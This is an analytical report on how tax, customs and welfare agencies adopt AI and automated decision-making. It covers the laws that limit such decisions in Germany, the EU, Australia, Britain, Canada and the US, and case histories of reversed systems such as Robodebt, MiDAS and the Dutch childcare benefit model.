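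Matching two records works when they carry the same taxpayer number, measure the same thing and come from parties who gain nothing by agreeing on a false figure. In the IRS matching programme, a mismatch may lead to a notice proposing more tax. The taxpayer can then explain, for instance, that the employer sent a wrong form.

VAT is designed to produce two records of each sale. The seller owes the tax and benefits from a low figure, while the buyer claims it back and benefits from a high one. Under stricter forms of electronic invoicing, businesses send every invoice to the tax authority, in some countries before the customer receives it. The authority can then compare the two records before paying a refund, rather than during an audit a year later.

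In the phone exporter's case, the wholesaler's invoice and the exporter's claim would both show €200,000 of VAT. The problem would be three transactions earlier, where a seller had issued invoices but paid no VAT. Software could flag the claim before the refund went out, but deciding what the exporter should have known would still require judgement.

Matching also helps train models, because each confirmed mismatch is an example of an incorrect return found without an audit. The models therefore don't depend entirely on cases that officials already found suspicious.

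Some evidence suggests that such data does speed automation. Close to 40% of administrations can pre-fill VAT returns, which RegFollower credits to technology such as electronic invoicing. About 30% of those, or roughly one administration in eight overall, can give some businesses a return that needs no changes. Hanna Lee, an OECD official, told a conference in June 2026 that, by tax authorities' own accounts, AI had cut the time they spend tracking VAT non-compliance from nine months to three (Bloomberg Government, *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says*, 2026).

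Uganda shows why collecting data isn't enough. *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*, an International Growth Centre guide by Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, cites a study of the country's VAT returns. In 79% of the monthly records that paired a seller with a buyer, the two firms had reported different values, and the tax authority had not detected this.

Flagging four records in five would not help auditors, who need to know which mismatches are typing errors and which are fraud. Ranking the mismatches requires judgement or a trained model, so invoice data can increase the need for AI as well as reduce it. Tanzania has taken a step in that direction by linking data from electronic cash registers to taxpayer files, which lets officers see discrepancies between receipts and invoices. But in most countries that introduced such registers, firms found ways around them.

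### Revenue that a ministry can count

A tax authority can calculate how much money it gains by choosing audits better, which few other enforcement agencies can do. If a model finds more unpaid tax with the same number of auditors, the finance ministry sees the benefit in its accounts.

The International Growth Centre reports that, in the Italian study, replacing the least productive 10% of audits with cases selected by a trained algorithm raised detected evasion by 38%. If 1,000 audits originally uncovered €10 million, or €10,000 each on average, the 100 replacements would have to average at least €38,000, nearly four times as much, to add the extra €3.8 million.

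This is better evidence than a survey because it compares two ways of choosing taxpayers within one country. It suggests that an authority can gain a great deal by delegating a small part of selection. But an algorithm trained on past audits has the most data on the kinds of taxpayers officials used to pick, so it may do worse with others. The study estimates what delegation would be worth, but does not show whether governments act on it.

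American experience gives some reason to think governments often don't let revenue guide their decisions. Audits in the United States bring in more than they cost, and NPR reports that the revenue lost from the 2025 cuts outweighs the savings on staff, yet the government dismissed auditors anyway. The prospect of revenue therefore seems to influence governments less than the Italian figure suggests, at least where politicians have other aims.

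Measuring results by revenue also affects which decisions an authority delegates first. About 77% of the $696 billion in US tax that goes unpaid or is paid late each year results from underreporting, yet most enforcement revenue comes from debts the IRS already knows about. Letters about those debts bring in money quickly. A complex audit of a partnership might bring in far more, but years later and after a dispute.

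Refusing refunds is attractive for the same reason as sending debt letters. If software refuses the phone exporter's claim, the treasury keeps €200,000 that day whether or not the refusal is right. A mistaken refusal costs the treasury money only if the company appeals and wins. A ministry that looks only at annual savings would, for some time, see no difference between a careless system and a careful one, and would probably prefer whichever refused more.

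### Who builds it

An authority that controls its own data, budget and computers can start a project without asking anyone. Individual units within the IRS had much of this freedom. GAO found several bodies overseeing individual uses of AI but none responsible for managing AI investments across the agency, and more than a quarter of inventory entries did not state a benefit. Such loose control probably increases the number of projects, but it does less to speed up delegation, which requires a senior official to accept the risk of letting a system decide.

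Tax authorities can get a working system sooner by using outside suppliers. In a survey of Commonwealth tax authorities, Mittra and colleagues found that 73% combined suppliers with their own staff. This and several other percentages in the survey suggest that only 15 authorities answered, so 73% means 11 of them. The supplier brings specialists whom the authority can't hire, and may also choose the settings that determine which taxpayers look risky. Mittra and colleagues advise authorities to keep their own data unit that can check the supplier's work.

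Shared standards make adoption easier for later countries, which don't have to invent a format or persuade software companies to support it. Finland's tax administration created a national authority for Peppol, an international network for exchanging electronic invoices, as part of a project that increased the use of such invoices by 93%.

Agencies also copy one another. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 studies and consultations with 21 experts about the obstacles governments face. It distinguishes imitation, which is common when nobody is sure what works, from legal and financial mandates and from professional norms. In the Bass model, mandates and norms are part of p, and imitation is part of q. The review does not measure the strength of these pressures, so it can't improve the rough estimates of p and q from the tax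 surveys.

### What holds authorities back

In 2025 the OECD published *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 200 government uses of AI. According to *OECD report finds limited AI use in tax administrations amid regulatory barriers* (Danes, 2025), the review found that rules on using tax data and data governance problems had limited adoption in tax administration. Tax secrecy laws protect people's financial privacy, but they can stop an authority from sending returns to an outside supplier or combining them with another agency's files.

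This seems to contradict the OECD's web page *AI in Government*, which lists tax authorities among the most experienced government users of AI. Both can be right, because the surveys count any administration that uses AI, while a review of published examples misses projects that authorities don't disclose, such as the IRS uses of AI that were too sensitive for its public inventory. Secrecy rules may also leave an authority with many small internal tools and few that combine data across government.

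Nikiforova and colleagues also identify old computer systems and missing skills as barriers. Replacing old systems is slow and brings a modest direct return. Mittra and colleagues describe how Finland trained more than 4,000 tax staff on new software, retired 70 older systems and saved €15 million to €20 million in computing costs. A country with paper files has more work to do, although AI that reads scanned documents could reduce it.

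Poorer authorities already have the ambition to use AI. Among the Commonwealth authorities in the survey, 76% expected AI and large-scale data analysis to transform their work fully, but only 27% (apparently four of 15) had a specialised team. The International Growth Centre reports that 80% had deployed AI-based processes "or were close to doing so" by the end of 2025, which could include authorities that had only signed a contract.

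Mittra and colleagues cite the full ITTI database, in which 48.5% of tax administrations use AI. In the OECD's comparison of 54 mostly richer administrations, about 72%, or 39, do. If both figures come from the same round, the smallest group that could include those 39 users and still give 48.5% has 97 members. On this rough calculation, eight of the other 43 administrations would use AI, or about one in five.

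A government can build capacity with a small staff. In 2015 Senegal's tax administration, with outside researchers, set up a unit of six data scientists. The unit digitized paper declarations, worked on audit selection and made it possible to cross-check declarations on a large scale. But many governments struggle to keep even six good analysts, because banks and telecoms companies want the same people.

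### Why tax is ahead of customs

Part of the gap between tax and customs arises because the surveys cover different countries and use different questions. It is fairer to compare the 10% of customs services that had fully deployed AI with the roughly one in five among tax authorities outside the OECD's group, though the tax figure can include authorities without full deployment.

The rest of the gap probably comes from a difference in evidence. When an importer declares shoes at €4 a pair, the customs service usually has no independent record of what the importer paid, because the foreign seller files with another government and the invoice comes from the importer. A tax office can often check a wage or a bank deposit against a second source, while a customs officer may have to open the container to check a declaration.

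Checking flagged cases also takes more work in customs than in tax. A tax authority can send 10,000 letters about mismatches overnight and let the recipients correct its errors. A customs service that doubles the number of containers it flags needs more officers, more space at the port and importers willing to wait. A better model improves the choice of containers but can't search them, so customs saves fewer staff by adopting one.

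A shortage of skills slows delegation in both tax offices and customs services. When the World Customs Organization asked customs services about their training needs, they named technical skills most often. Customs services have less independent data to learn from than tax offices, so they need better analysts to get the same result. This disadvantage would shrink if more exporting countries shared their export declarations, because customs services would then have a second record of the price of the goods.

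## What the law allows a system to decide

An authority with good data and skilled staff may still lack the legal power to let software refuse a claim. Most countries have few rules on software that only flags or ranks cases. Stricter rules usually begin where no official takes part in the decision, which is the line between levels 2 and 3. Few laws distinguish level 3 from level 4. If a refusal takes effect after ten days because nobody opened the file, it generally counts as a decision made without a person.

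| Level | What the law commonly requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special permission | German law sets no strong barrier to software that assists officials |
| 2 | An official who really decides | Italy's 2025 AI law makes that person solely responsible |
| 3 | Usually the same as level 4 | EU data protection law applies to decisions "based solely" on automated processing |
| 4 | A law that authorises it | Germany's general rule also excludes decisions that involve discretion |

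### Germany's limit

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when it can choose the legal consequence. For example, a regulator that "may" fine a firm can choose whether to fine it and how much. An authority has a margin of judgement when it assesses whether a legal condition is met and a court will not substitute its own assessment, as with an examiner's mark on an essay.

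The law therefore allows automation only where a decision involves no discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany* that lawmakers wanted to confine automation to cases that software could handle easily and courts could review in full. The lawmakers also wanted the legislature, not the agencies, to choose which procedures to automate.

The German concept of discretion is narrower than the test used for speed cameras, which was whether two competent officials could properly reach different outcomes. Two auditors may well disagree about whether the phone exporter should have known of the fraud. But German VAT law requires a refusal once that condition is met, and a court can decide the question afresh, so German lawyers would call this a *bound* decision, meaning one without discretion. Some scholars read section 35a as keeping algorithms out of bound decisions with vague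 conditions, such as a "prevailing public interest", but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no basis for that reading in the section's history. If they are right, a statute could let a model decide whether the exporter should have known of the fraud, a possibility that hardly mattered before language models.

Tax has its own, looser rule in Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, which comes from the same reform. It lets tax offices assess, correct and cancel taxes by fully automated means unless there is cause for an official to handle the case, and it does not mention discretion. A case goes to an official if the risk management system flags it, if staff pick it in a random check, or if the taxpayer writes something in the return's comment field. The technical details of the risk system are secret, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, and officials must check the cases it flags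 by hand. The system thus works at level 1 for returns it flags and at level 4 for those it passes.

The legislature can also move the limit by abolishing discretion, as the same reform did for late returns. If a taxpayer files an income tax return in January that was due at the end of July, the office may charge a penalty unless the taxpayer has a plausible excuse. If the return arrives in March, more than 14 months after the end of the tax year, the office must generally charge one. The penalty is 0.25% of the outstanding tax, and at least €25, for each month or part of a month. If €20,000 is outstanding and the return arrives in mid-March, it is eight months late and the penalty is €400, which software can add to the assessment.

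A ministry can achieve something similar without a new statute by issuing instructions that fix how every office must use its discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case of permissible automation. Automation may also be lawful where the facts leave only one legal option.

The consequences of breaking section 35a depend on the breach. If an authority automates a decision without an authorising provision, the decision is unlawful but usually valid until somebody challenges it, and the challenge may fail if the error did not affect the outcome. If software exercises discretion that the law gave to an official, the decision may be void from the start.

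Outside tax, German authorities have barely used full automation. The few examples include broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. The discretion clause may be part of the reason, as may the need for a separate legal provision each time and many Germans' distrust of how the state handles their data. Seven German states have copied the clause. Bavaria left it out of its 2022 digital law, which instead requires regular checks that algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, as well as a non-digital way to get advice and a hearing. If Bavarian authorities automate much more than their neighbours over the next few years, the clause was probably a real obstacle.

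### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the person has given explicit consent, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

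Tax authorities depend on the third exception. The regulation's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as possible purposes of such a law, so Article 22 mainly requires states to legislate before they automate tax enforcement. Police and prosecutors come under a separate 2016 directive, which also allows automated decisions if the law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

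The phone exporter could not rely on Article 22, because the GDPR protects people and the exporter is a company. A sole trader who made the same claim could rely on it. Much of the enforcement described so far, including most VAT refunds and customs declarations, concerns companies, so EU data protection law restrains it less than the wording of Article 22 suggests.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan, and a lender had turned a woman down after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender decided. The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, she would struggle to get an explanation, since the lender did not know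 how the score was calculated and the agency had formally decided nothing.

The SCHUFA reasoning could apply to public authorities. Suppose a model scores sole traders' refund claims from 0 to 100, and an auditor signs a refusal for nearly every claim above 80. This is formally level 2, but a court applying the SCHUFA test might find that the score had decided the claims. If so, an authority that relies on its officials' signatures to avoid Article 22 would need a law that authorises automated decisions.

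One commentator cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer thinks the ruling may weaken protection. A claimant can fairly easily establish whether a human took part in a decision, but it is hard to prove from outside how much the score influenced it. An authority could also argue that its auditors agree with the score because it is usually right. The court's test better reflects how decisions are made, but applying it requires evidence that authorities hold, such as how often auditors override the score.

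In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that governments had removed the change from their draft by early 2026. The wider package was on its way to the European Parliament in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Either version would matter more to banks than to tax offices, because the proposal kept the exception for decisions that the law authorises.

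Some countries set stricter limits than the EU. Italy's AI law of September 2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support a person who remains solely responsible for the decision, which in effect sets a ceiling at level 2. The Spanish region of Aragon prohibits automated decisions that require subjective criteria, but other regions can set their own rules, and Galicia has encouraged public bodies to use algorithms. *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compares eleven legal systems and finds that most have no general legal basis for automation. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This would rule out relying solely on a model that retrains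 itself on each week's audits, but not on one that officials test and freeze before use.

### What the AI Act covers, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their purpose. It bans a few practices, including using only a personality profile to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also lists *high-risk* uses, which are lawful but carry duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

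For law enforcement, the high-risk list covers five uses:

- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- judging how reliable evidence is
- assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, where this does not rest on profiling alone
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

For migration and border control, it covers polygraphs, risk assessments of people who want to enter or have entered, and help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications. It also covers systems that identify people, except for checks of travel documents.

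Recital 59, a passage in the Act's preamble, keeps tax and customs authorities out of the law enforcement category when they use AI in administrative proceedings. Recitals guide interpretation and do not bind as articles do, but this one is specific. A model that picks VAT refunds to refuse therefore falls outside the category, even if a wrong refusal could bankrupt the company. If the same authority built a model for its criminal investigators, the high-risk rules could apply. The difference is the model's intended purpose, even though the two models might use the same data and produce nearly the same list of suspects.

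According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk, so an authority can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding an official to the process. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but never for a system that profiles people. The draft also treats several linked AI agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A police force that split a suspect's assessment among agents that read documents, score the suspect and write the report would still have a high-risk system.

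In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis reads the Act as making fully automated decisions unlawful. That reading seems too strong. The Commission's draft states that classifying a system as high-risk does not prohibit it, and the Act's duty of human oversight applies to high-risk systems, a category that generally excludes administrative tax tools.

As of December 2026, most of this has not yet taken effect. An amendment changed the dates on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates.

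| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including crime prediction from profiles alone | 2 February 2025 |
| Most general provisions | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, including police and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Even the 2027 date will not apply to every system. The 2024 text exempted high-risk systems already in use until their design changed significantly, and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified this grace period. So a police force has some reason to install a system before December 2027.

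The Commission reviewed the high-risk list in May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change it, so tax enforcement is unlikely to be added soon. Supervision is also limited. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that nearly a year after the deadline for appointing supervisors, only five member states had given final notification of their contact point for enforcing the Act, and three had given provisional notification.

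### Whose decision it is

Where a statute gives a power to "an officer", a computer's use of it raises the question of who legally made the decision. Austria normally requires an official's signature on written decisions, but its federal tax law treats automated decisions as approved by the competent authority. Many Australian federal statutes contain similar provisions. Under the Migration Act, the minister may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law treats as the minister's own. If a program malfunctions, the minister can replace its decision with one more favourable to the applicant.

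Without such a clause, a computer's output may not count as a legal decision. In 2018 an Australian federal court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle a man's tax debt for a lump sum, which he had paid. A majority of the judges held that the letter contained no decision to waive the remaining interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The tax office could still pursue him for that interest.

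In 2023, Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt scheme, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies how computer programs make or contribute substantially to decisions that significantly affect people.

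In 2017 a British tax tribunal cancelled a company's late-filing penalties because a computer had determined them and the law required an officer to do so. About three years later, the Finance Act 2020 removed this obstacle by allowing the tax authority to do by computer what an officer could do. The Act treated the new rule as always having been in force, except in some cases already decided.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also relaxed Britain's version of Article 22. Since early 2026, organisations may make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Police can postpone these safeguards, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.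 A minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could move the boundary between levels 2 and 3 without a new act.

Canada comes closest to regulating by delegation level. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy rather than a statute, took effect in 2019. Federal departments assess their own systems with a questionnaire and must publish the result, which places each system in one of four impact levels according to how serious and reversible its effects are. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. A short delay to a permit might fall in the lower half and a deportation in the upper.

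In the United States, the White House budget office sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its 2024 memorandum set out safeguards for AI that affects people's rights, including AI used to choose whom to audit. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with a memorandum that covers high-impact AI. Agencies had a year to put in place testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal for each system, or stop using it, though senior officials can grant waivers. In autumn 2026, after that deadline, the IRS still had not finished impact assessments for some systems it was already using.

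An older rule in American tax law can also make it easier to impose a penalty by software than through an examiner. Since 1998 a supervisor has had to approve most tax penalties in writing, unless a computer calculates them automatically. In 2019 the US Tax Court applied this exception to a 20% penalty for understating tax, which IRS software had imposed on a couple without any examiner reviewing it.

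### Years between use and law

The table compares roughly when authorities began using each system with the date of the law that first authorised or limited it.

| System | In use from | Law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch camera fines | 1990 | Authorised, 1990 | None |
| Canadian sorting of visa applications | 2018 | Limited, 2019 | 1 year |
| Australian electronic visas | 1996 | Authorised, 2001 | 5 years |
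| German language analysis of asylum seekers | 2017 | Limited, from December 2027 | At least 10 years |
| British tax notices issued by computer | 1990s | Authorised, 2020 | Over 20 years |
| German tax and welfare decisions | 1960s | Fully automated decisions authorised, 2017 | About 50 years |
| IRS scores for selecting audits | About 1970 | Limited, 2024 | Over 50 years |

The starting dates are imprecise. German computers in the 1960s automated routine mass procedures, which is much less than deciding whole cases. Legislators recognised partly automated decisions in 1976, and counting from that year would shorten the German gap to about 40 years. The asylum entry assumes that the EU's high-risk category for examining asylum claims covers the language tool.

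The selection of cases also exaggerates the delay. If an agency waited for permission before building anything, there is no early date to record, so long gaps are easier to find than cases where the law held a project back. Canada's immigration law, for example, had allowed electronic systems to make decisions since 2015, three years before the visa sorting began.

Taxpayer scoring, at level 1, went on for half a century with little specific regulation, so a forecaster can expect more of it without new laws. Rule automation, at level 4, also began before legislation covered it, and legislatures mostly approved it afterwards. None of these precedents involves a model that makes a contested judgement against someone. A missing statute is a more serious obstacle there, because the person has a motive to sue and, in the EU, often a legal right to rely on. The British example suggests that a determined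 government can remove such an obstacle within a few years.

### Should a person have to decide?

Those who want the law to require a human decision argue first that no designer can foresee every relevant fact. An exporter's records may have burned in a warehouse fire, or a frightened employee may have forged them. German law requires authorities that use automated procedures to consider relevant facts from the parties that the automatic process would miss, but somebody still has to notice those facts. The second argument is that an official who signs a refusal is responsible for it, and can explain it to a court or a superior and lose a job over it. The third argument is political. A government that needs thousands of officials to fine or detain people depends on their willingness to do it, and some of them may refuse an unjust order, a check that is lost when software decides alone.

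A common objection is that the required approval can be a formality. An official with 80 files a day may approve whatever the system proposes, and the signature then mainly shifts the blame to someone who had no time to judge the case. German scholars worry that at level 2, where the law imposes few limits, officials may stop exercising the discretion it gives them.

Caputo adds that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges, and that a fault in a program, once found, can be easier to correct than a fault in a person. Requiring human decisions also delays refunds to honest claimants. These points are strongest where outcomes are easy to verify. It is hard to verify whether an exporter should have known about a fraud, so a faulty model might go uncorrected for years.

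Some laws require a person to be involved only in decisions against someone. Canada's visa sorting let software approve the eligibility of simple applications and left refusals to officers, and German tax offices must look at the returns their system flags as suspicious. China's law, as De Bellis describes it, forbids burdensome decisions based solely on technology without human oversight. Such rules are easier to check than a demand for meaningful involvement, because an auditor can count the refusals that no official opened, but they still allow an official to sign a refusal without reading it.

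The law can also regulate what the authority must be able to show. De Bellis compares how eleven legal systems would treat a tax demand and fraud penalty that an algorithm issued without explanation to a taxpayer whose income and tax had not changed from the year before. In Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, a court would annul it for lack of reasons. In Germany and Estonia, the authority would probably fail for lack of proof. In Germany, a fraud penalty case would also go to a criminal court, which does not admit algorithms as evidence. These are experts' answers to a hypothetical case, but they suggest that a statute permitting automated penalties would not be enough without a system that can give reasons a judge accepts.

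## Delegation that was stopped or reversed

Many real people have been in the position of De Bellis's hypothetical taxpayer, who receives a demand and a penalty without an explanation. Between 2015 and 2020, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each stopped at least one automated system for finding fraud or overpayment. These systems dealt mainly with benefits, so most of the people affected had little money for lawyers.

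### Robodebt

Robodebt, officially the Income Compliance Program, compared the earnings that Australians on benefits reported each fortnight with the wages their employers reported to the tax office, often as one total for the year. By law, each fortnight's payment depends on what the person actually earned in it. According to an overview by the royal commission into the program, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the software prompted people to explain any gap online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, it spread that total evenly over the fortnights, raised a debt wherever the average was too high for the benefit paid, and could add a 10% penalty.

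Suppose a waiter earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and receives benefits for the other half. The wages average A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year. The waiter truthfully declared no income while unemployed, but the software counts A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights and issues a demand for repayment.

Robodebt removed the human investigation. According to Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts*, software had picked out such mismatches since 2001, but officials then assessed them by hand. Each year they took the 20,000 or so most suspicious files, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer give details. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention"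 in calculating and notifying debts in this online phase, which makes it level 4. Unlike a camera fine, it was not rule automation, because the rule in the code differed from the one in the statute.

By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those whose cases the online system had handled. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper arguing for the royal commission, counts about 433,000 people with unlawful debts, more than the number refunded because many never paid anything. Some of the people with debts went without food, and some died by suicide.

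Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. After a press outcry, the department paused the system in January 2017, then resumed it when the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that April that it was lawful. Meanwhile, tribunal members set aside individual debts, but nobody published their rulings and the department carried on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled colleagues preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and the other misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four others.

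Two Federal Court cases ended Robodebt. In September 2019 the government's top legal adviser concluded that averages alone could not prove a debt, and on 19 November a minister announced that the department would stop relying on them. Services Australia's *Information about Robodebt* dates the debts from July 2015 to November 2019, a period of four years and four months. The Australian Government's response to the royal commission puts the end in mid-2020.

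People affected by robodebt shared about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average would be about A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028.

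SBS News puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to be the sum of the cancelled debts, the 2022 payments and the new A$548.5 million settlement. The state had never collected about A$1 billion of the cancelled debts, so the cash cost is closer to A$1.4 billion. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' reports, and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, the same error as in Robodebt. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer in time, the software could determine that they had committed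 fraud. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, so a claimant overpaid by $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest, which the agency could take from wages and tax refunds.

Fraud requires intent, and examiners used to judge whether somebody meant to deceive. MiDAS took over that judgement at level 4 and made it with fixed rules. The judgement is similar to deciding whether the phone exporter should have known about the carousel.

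The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false.

Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August, after 22 months. It refunded about $21 million. The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that claimants could also seek damages, and the state agreed that year to pay $20 million.

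### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefit. From 2013 it scored applications with a model trained on past correct and incorrect applications. The model used information about the applicant's family and finances and, between 2016 and 2018, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores, usually without knowing why the scores were high. The model worked at level 1.

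The human judgment that disappeared was in a later step, the decision about how much to reclaim. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €12,000 and could not show payment of the last €300 of their own share might have to repay the full €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Software did not produce this reading, and a separate fraud team treated all the clients of certain childminding agencies as suspects without using a model. The model selected people for a process that officials and judges had made harsh, and nobody has established how much of the harm its scores caused.

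The parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the affair. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority withdrew the model that summer, after about seven years, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. By early 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so compensation will total at least €1.2 billion.

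### SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch agencies pool their files to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. A decree of September 2014 allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, housing, education, debts and health insurance. Municipalities used it on particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. The software produced a list of addresses worth investigating (level 1), which replaced an official's own reason for looking at a household. People on the list were not told.

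On 5 February 2020, in a case brought by civil rights groups, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the state would not disclose the risk model and nobody could check it for bias. The court awarded no compensation, and the government did not appeal. SyRI had lasted five years and five months. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had not yet uncovered any new fraud. There is no count of people wrongly fined because of SyRI.

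### Whether a better model would have helped

| System | In use | Years | Level | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 to November 2019 | 4.3 | 4 | Fixed rules |
| MiDAS fraud findings | October 2013 to August 2015 | 1.8 | 4 | Fixed rules |
| Dutch childcare model | 2013 to mid-2020 | about 7 | 1 | Learned from past cases |
| SyRI | September 2014 to February 2020 | 5.4 | 1 | Undisclosed |

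The two systems that decided cases by themselves were cruder than the others. The royal commission described Robodebt as "extremely rigid" business rules, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Dutch state told the court that SyRI was not self-learning, but the judges could not verify this.

Modern AI might avoid some of these failures. Australia removed its compliance officers because they were expensive, and an AI agent that requested and read payslips would do their work cheaply instead of skipping it. Better data helps even more. Australian employers now report wages every payday, so there is much less need to average them.

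Robodebt also faced a legal objection, that an average is not evidence of what one person earned in one fortnight. A learned model's estimate that somebody probably under-reported is open to the same objection. A model that was right 95% of the time would still wrongly accuse 20,000 people over 400,000 letters, and they would find its reasoning harder to challenge than a division by 26. Robodebt lasted even though officials had the legal warning in 2014 and the press reports in 2016.

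*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to build a better model for checking welfare applications. The city used a model whose workings staff could inspect, found that it wrongly flagged too many migrants, and reweighted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot, the model then wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women too often and did no better than caseworkers, and Amsterdam dropped it. This is one city and one fairly simple model, but the city took the precautions that critics of the childcare model had asked for.

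### A yearly rate of reversal

The simplest estimate of the hazard rate is the number of reversals divided by the years the systems ran. The four systems ran for about 18.5 years in total, so the rate is 4 divided by 18.5, or about 22% a year. At that rate, fewer than a third of systems would last five years.

The figure is nearly worthless as a forecast because the sample includes only systems that were stopped. The IRS has scored tax returns for audit since about 1970, and including that one system adds some 56 years without a reversal and cuts the rate to about 5%. The last two rows below add invented numbers for the systems nobody has counted.

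| What the estimate includes | Reversals | Years in use | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four cases | 4 | 18.5 | 22% |
| Plus the IRS audit scores | 4 | 74.5 | 5.4% |
| Plus 40 systems that each ran six years undisturbed | 4 | 314.5 | 1.3% |
| Plus 10 systems that agencies quietly dropped after two years | 14 | 334.5 | 4.2% |

Delegations that quietly survive or quietly fail don't make the news. Leaving out the survivors makes the estimated reversal rate too high, while leaving out the failures makes it too low, and the two errors need not cancel out. If the Australian tribunal's unpublished rulings had been the only sign of trouble, Robodebt might have seemed to be a surviving system for years longer.

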